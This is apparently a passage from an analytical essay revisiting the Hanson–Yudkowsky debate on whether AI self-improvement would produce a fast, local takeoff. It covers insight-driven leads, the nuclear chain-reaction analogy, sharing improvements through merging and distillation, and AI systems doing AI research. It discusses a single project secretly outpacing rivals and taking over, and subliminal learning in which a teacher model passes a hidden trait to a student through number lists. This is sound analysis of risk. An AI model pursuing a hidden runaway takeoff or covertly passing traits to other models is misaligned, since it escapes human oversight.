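In 2008 Hanson suggested that insights follow something like a power law, in which a few help with a wide range of problems and a great many help with only a few. Whether this supports his side depends on how steep the curve is. Suppose there are 10,000 insights. If the *n*th largest contributes 1/*n*² as much as the largest, the top ten supply 94% of the total. If it contributes 1/*n* as much, they supply only 30%. The estimate described earlier, in which two changes produced most of the algorithmic gain since 2012, looks more like the steep curve, though it rests on a long extrapolation.

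If only a few insights matter, large leads are more likely. If two teams each have an even chance of having found any given insight, and all *n* insights are equally valuable, the typical gap between the teams (the standard deviation) is 1/√(2*n*) of the total, or 22% for ten insights and about 2% for a thousand. Hanson agreed with the principle. His 2008 list of things that let one competitor pull ahead included "lumpy design", where quality depends on a few crucial choices.

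But an insight may be easy to copy. At the 2011 debate, an audience member remarked that one key idea leaks more easily than a vast database of linked knowledge. Hanson answered that what matters is who has the idea at a given moment. If each team has thirty insights that the other lacks, their advantages nearly cancel out, but if a single insight is decisive, one team will have it alone for a while. Both remarks seem right. Researchers at Google published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it the following year, whereas nobody could have reproduced Cyc's knowledge base from a paper. Insights probably produce bigger but shorter leads than content does. Whether a lead of a few months is long enough for a local takeoff depends on how fast the leader is improving.

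### The chain reaction

Yudkowsky based his picture of self-improvement on the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The number *k* is the average number of neutrons from one split that cause another. With 57 layers in place and the control rods pulled out far enough, *k* reached 1.0006, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes.

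A quantity that changes by a factor of *k* at each step has changed by a factor of *kⁿ* after *n* steps. At 1.0006, the number of steps it takes to double is

$$n = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln 1.0006} \approx 1{,}155.$$

At 0.9994, the quantity instead halves about every 1,155 steps and dies away. The two values differ by about a tenth of a percent, so someone watching a single step could hardly tell them apart. If Yudkowsky was right that AI behaves similarly, with *k* as the number of further improvements instead of neutrons, its progress might look unremarkable just below the threshold and very different just above it.

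The speed of growth depends on how long each step takes, as well as on *k*. In Fermi's pile, some neutrons appeared only after a delay, which lengthened the average step. Yudkowsky noted that when a reaction can sustain itself without these late neutrons, the output can double in a tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast as in Fermi's pile, even with *k* still at 1.0006. For an AI, a step might take as long as thinking of a change to the code, or as long as training a new model. If every improvement needs a month of training on all the available chips, even a *k* of 2 gives only one doubling a month.

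An AI with a *k* slightly below 1 could also be very important as long as people kept working on it. Suppose that researchers contribute one improvement at each step and the AI adds whatever improvements follow from it. The rate of improvement settles at 1/(1 − *k*) times what the researchers would manage alone. This multiple is 1.25 for the compiler described earlier, which has a *k* of 0.2, and about 1,667 for an AI with a *k* of 0.9994. Such an AI would never take off by itself, but the laboratory that had it might still get far ahead of the others.

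Yudkowsky called the comparison with a reactor inexact, because a programmer can't apply the same improvement to the same code twice. As an AI uses up the easy improvements, *k* may fall. Suppose it starts at 1.1 and falls by 1% at each step. The number of improvements per step rises for ten steps, peaks at 1.65 times its starting level and then falls. If *k* falls by only 0.1% at each step, the peak is about 98 times the starting level. These figures are invented, but they show why a takeoff requires *k* to stay above 1, or new insights to keep pushing it back up.

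Hanson doubted that AIs' ability to redesign themselves would cause a fast, local takeoff. In a real economy, he wrote, dozens of factors speed one another up, yet together they usually produce steady exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate. Anyone who picks two of these factors and ignores the rest can build a model in which growth goes to infinity. He noted in 2013 that dozens of influences on growth had come and gone over the last few million years, but only the arrival of humans, farming and industry had suddenly and lastingly raised the overall rate. He thought AI self-redesign would be one more influence, unlikely to cause a fourth jump without some special reason.

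Yudkowsky's reason was that human minds are full of visible flaws. Scientists chase red herrings, cling to silly ideas and spend little of their time on the key steps. He estimated that correcting such flaws would speed up the thinking part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson replied that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car. This is a good answer to the claim that improvements would be easy to find, but it doesn't show that there are few of them. Hanson had already granted that evolution's clumsiness leaves room for substantial improvements.

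Scarce computing power could slow both routes, since training on large amounts of text uses the same chips as testing new designs. Yudkowsky had considered the possibility that an AI would already use so much hardware, or benefit so little from more, that it couldn't take off just by acquiring a hundred times as much. He thought this less likely than a smaller program quickly outgrowing its makers. Today's leading models, which companies train in enormous data centres, are much closer to the case he thought less likely.

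### Whether AIs can trade what they learn

Even a *k* far above 1 would produce a shared takeoff if rivals got every improvement soon after its discovery. In December 2008 Yudkowsky argued that they wouldn't. He said AI builders couldn't buy a standard database of processed knowledge and plug it in, and that programmers found it easier to have a new program relearn everything from raw examples. He thought even two AIs with the same code would have trouble sharing what they learned. If each formed its own concepts when it first saw an apple, their thoughts would in effect be in different languages.

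Yudkowsky expected the same difficulty with improvements to code, because a program can change its own code much more easily than it can sell the change to a program with a different design. He thought very general algorithms might still be worth selling, but the buyer would have to understand the algorithm and know how to install it. An AI that can do this can do AI theory, and he expected the takeoff to begin before there were many such AIs.

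Hanson answered that almost every technology starts in many different forms and then converges. Early inventors tried steam-powered cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes. Once people learn what works, they settle on common standards, and those who keep using odd ones tend to be marginalized. He thought AI designs varied so much in 2008 because researchers were writing papers and building demonstrations instead of products. He mentioned Cyc again because its whole point was that researchers neglect compatibility and sharing, so his case for Cyc was also part of his case against a local takeoff.

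By 2013 Yudkowsky took a shared takeoff more seriously, partly because of Hanson's argument and partly because open-source chess programs had improved faster as a result of their developers sharing algorithms. He still expected a local takeoff, mainly because he thought the returns on self-improvement would be very high. As a deliberately extreme case, he imagined a trick that produces superintelligence five seconds after somebody finds it. The runner-up would almost certainly not find it in the same five seconds, so everyone's willingness to share would hardly matter.

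Yudkowsky also warned that "shared" improvements might not be shared with people. AIs could pass them to one another, but he pointed out that nobody can install a new algorithm in a human brain. He compared humanity in that situation to a country that can't receive investment or adopt new technology.

The 2023 scorecard gave Hanson a clear win on sharing both knowledge and improvements. AI designs had converged on neural networks, and largely on the transformer, so an improvement to the transformer would help with speech, images and text. Developers routinely used one network's internal representations as a starting point for other tasks. They could even merge two versions of an image generator by averaging their weights.

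Several commenters disagreed. One would have given the point to Yudkowsky because laboratories mostly retrain their systems from scratch and reuse surprisingly little. Another thought that two language models could barely exchange knowledge except by training on each other's output. As a test, a third proposed training one model on text that includes a certain fact and another on text that doesn't, then trying to move the fact from the first model to the second. Others replied that people had merged language models too, but accepted that this generally requires the models to share a starting point and the early part of their training.

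This requirement exists because the units in a layer of a network can be in any order. Suppose one network has a unit that responds to cats followed by one that responds to dogs, and another network has them in the opposite order. Both work equally well, but averaging their weights position by position produces two units that each respond partly to cats and partly to dogs. Ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and real networks have thousands of units in each layer. Two copies of one trained model begin with the same order and usually keep it during further training, so averaging them can work. Yudkowsky's remark about different languages fairly describes separately trained models, although the experiment that matched images with words suggests that such languages can be similar enough to translate.

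### Copying through text

Developers can transfer knowledge from one model to another without translating the first model's internal language. In distillation, one model, the student, trains on answers that another, the teacher, produces. In January 2025 DeepSeek used its R1 model to produce about 800,000 examples and trained several smaller models on them, including some that Alibaba and Meta had built. One student, an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition. DeepSeek also trained a model of the same size and family by trial and error, without a teacher, and it solved only 47%.

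In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A student model trained on these lists became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal, though the lists never mentioned owls. This happened when teacher and student came from the same original model, but generally not when they came from different ones. Copying through text can evidently leave some traits out when the models are unrelated. The result supports Yudkowsky's view of internal representations, while DeepSeek's result shows that rivals can get a great deal without those representations.

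Hanson's side of this comparison matters more for a local takeoff, because rivals can keep up if they copy the leader's abilities, even indirectly. But distillation requires training on the leading model's answers, and a company can withhold those by keeping the model to itself. Yudkowsky's 2013 description of an extremely local takeoff included leading projects that don't publish most of their research. Secrecy now looks like a more serious obstacle to sharing than the incompatibility he stressed in 2008.

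One measure of how well knowledge spreads is the lag between the best closed models and the best open ones, whose weights anybody can download. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models were about three months behind on average. That lag is short by the standards of most industries, but the estimate covers only released models, so it leaves out any lead a company has with a model it uses internally.

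What a three-month lag means depends on the speed of progress. If the leader's ability doubles every *D* months, a rival three months behind faces a gap of 2^(3/*D*). The doubling times in this table are only examples:

| Leader's doubling time | Leader's advantage over a rival three months behind |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.7 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |
| 1 week | about 8,000 times |

A lag that hardly matters at a slow speed would be decisive at a fast one. In 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that speeding up one thing makes a local outcome more likely if all other speeds stay the same, but they had different expectations about the other speeds. If rivals get similar AI systems and use them to catch up faster, the lag shrinks too. If it shrinks in proportion to the doubling time, the leader's advantage stays at 1.7 times at any speed.

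### AI systems that do AI research

In his closing posts of 2008, Hanson guessed that an unimportant AI's capability would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or about sixty doublings, before it could take over the world. To do this in a week, it would have to double about every three hours. Yudkowsky answered that this didn't sound right. He expected that an AI would need some years of work to reach the critical point, and would then improve by a factor of between a hundred and a million before it developed nanotechnology.

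Yudkowsky also said that his main argument would survive a two-year takeoff, which is much slower than the weeks or hours in his definition of foom. Hanson objected that if people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secret for two years would be difficult but hardly unheard of. His case therefore depends less on extreme speed than on one project staying ahead while remaining hidden or protected.

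AI companies have begun to measure how much of their own research AI systems do. Anthropic (September 2026) reported in a post that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is a serious weakness when measuring what those models can do.

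A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is very fast, but its direct effect on the speed of research is limited. If Claude finished its 26% of the work instantly and without supervision, and the staff spent all their time on the other 74%, the company would complete its work at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. At 90% the limit would be 10 times, and at 99%, 100 times. The last few tasks that only people can do would therefore matter more than all the progress so far. Even these limits are too high if researchers have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

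OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that by its own measurements it now had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still choose the priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

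An independent test found a similar division of labour. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few for a general conclusion, but they suggest that the agents were better at carrying out research than at judging what would make a good result. Such judgement is closer to what Yudkowsky meant by insight.

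None of these figures is an estimate of *k*. A company could have AI do nearly all of its research and still have a *k* below 1 if each new model made the next one only slightly easier to build. To estimate *k*, researchers would have to compare how much progress the same number of people make on the same chips when using an older model and a newer one. They would then have to repeat the comparison over several generations of models to see whether the gains were growing or shrinking.

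In 2008 Yudkowsky described a path that would count against his view to some degree. Programmers with only partial insight build an AI that performs many tasks well but can't do AI theory, and they improve it fairly smoothly until it reaches average human ability. Progress in language models up to the mid-2020s looked a lot like this, since researchers did nearly all the work of improving them. He also described an outcome that his analysis ruled out, in which researchers improve an AI past the level of a very smart human and it keeps improving smoothly without ever understanding its own workings well enough to take over that work. People may soon be able to check this forecast, because AI systems lead a growing share of the research.
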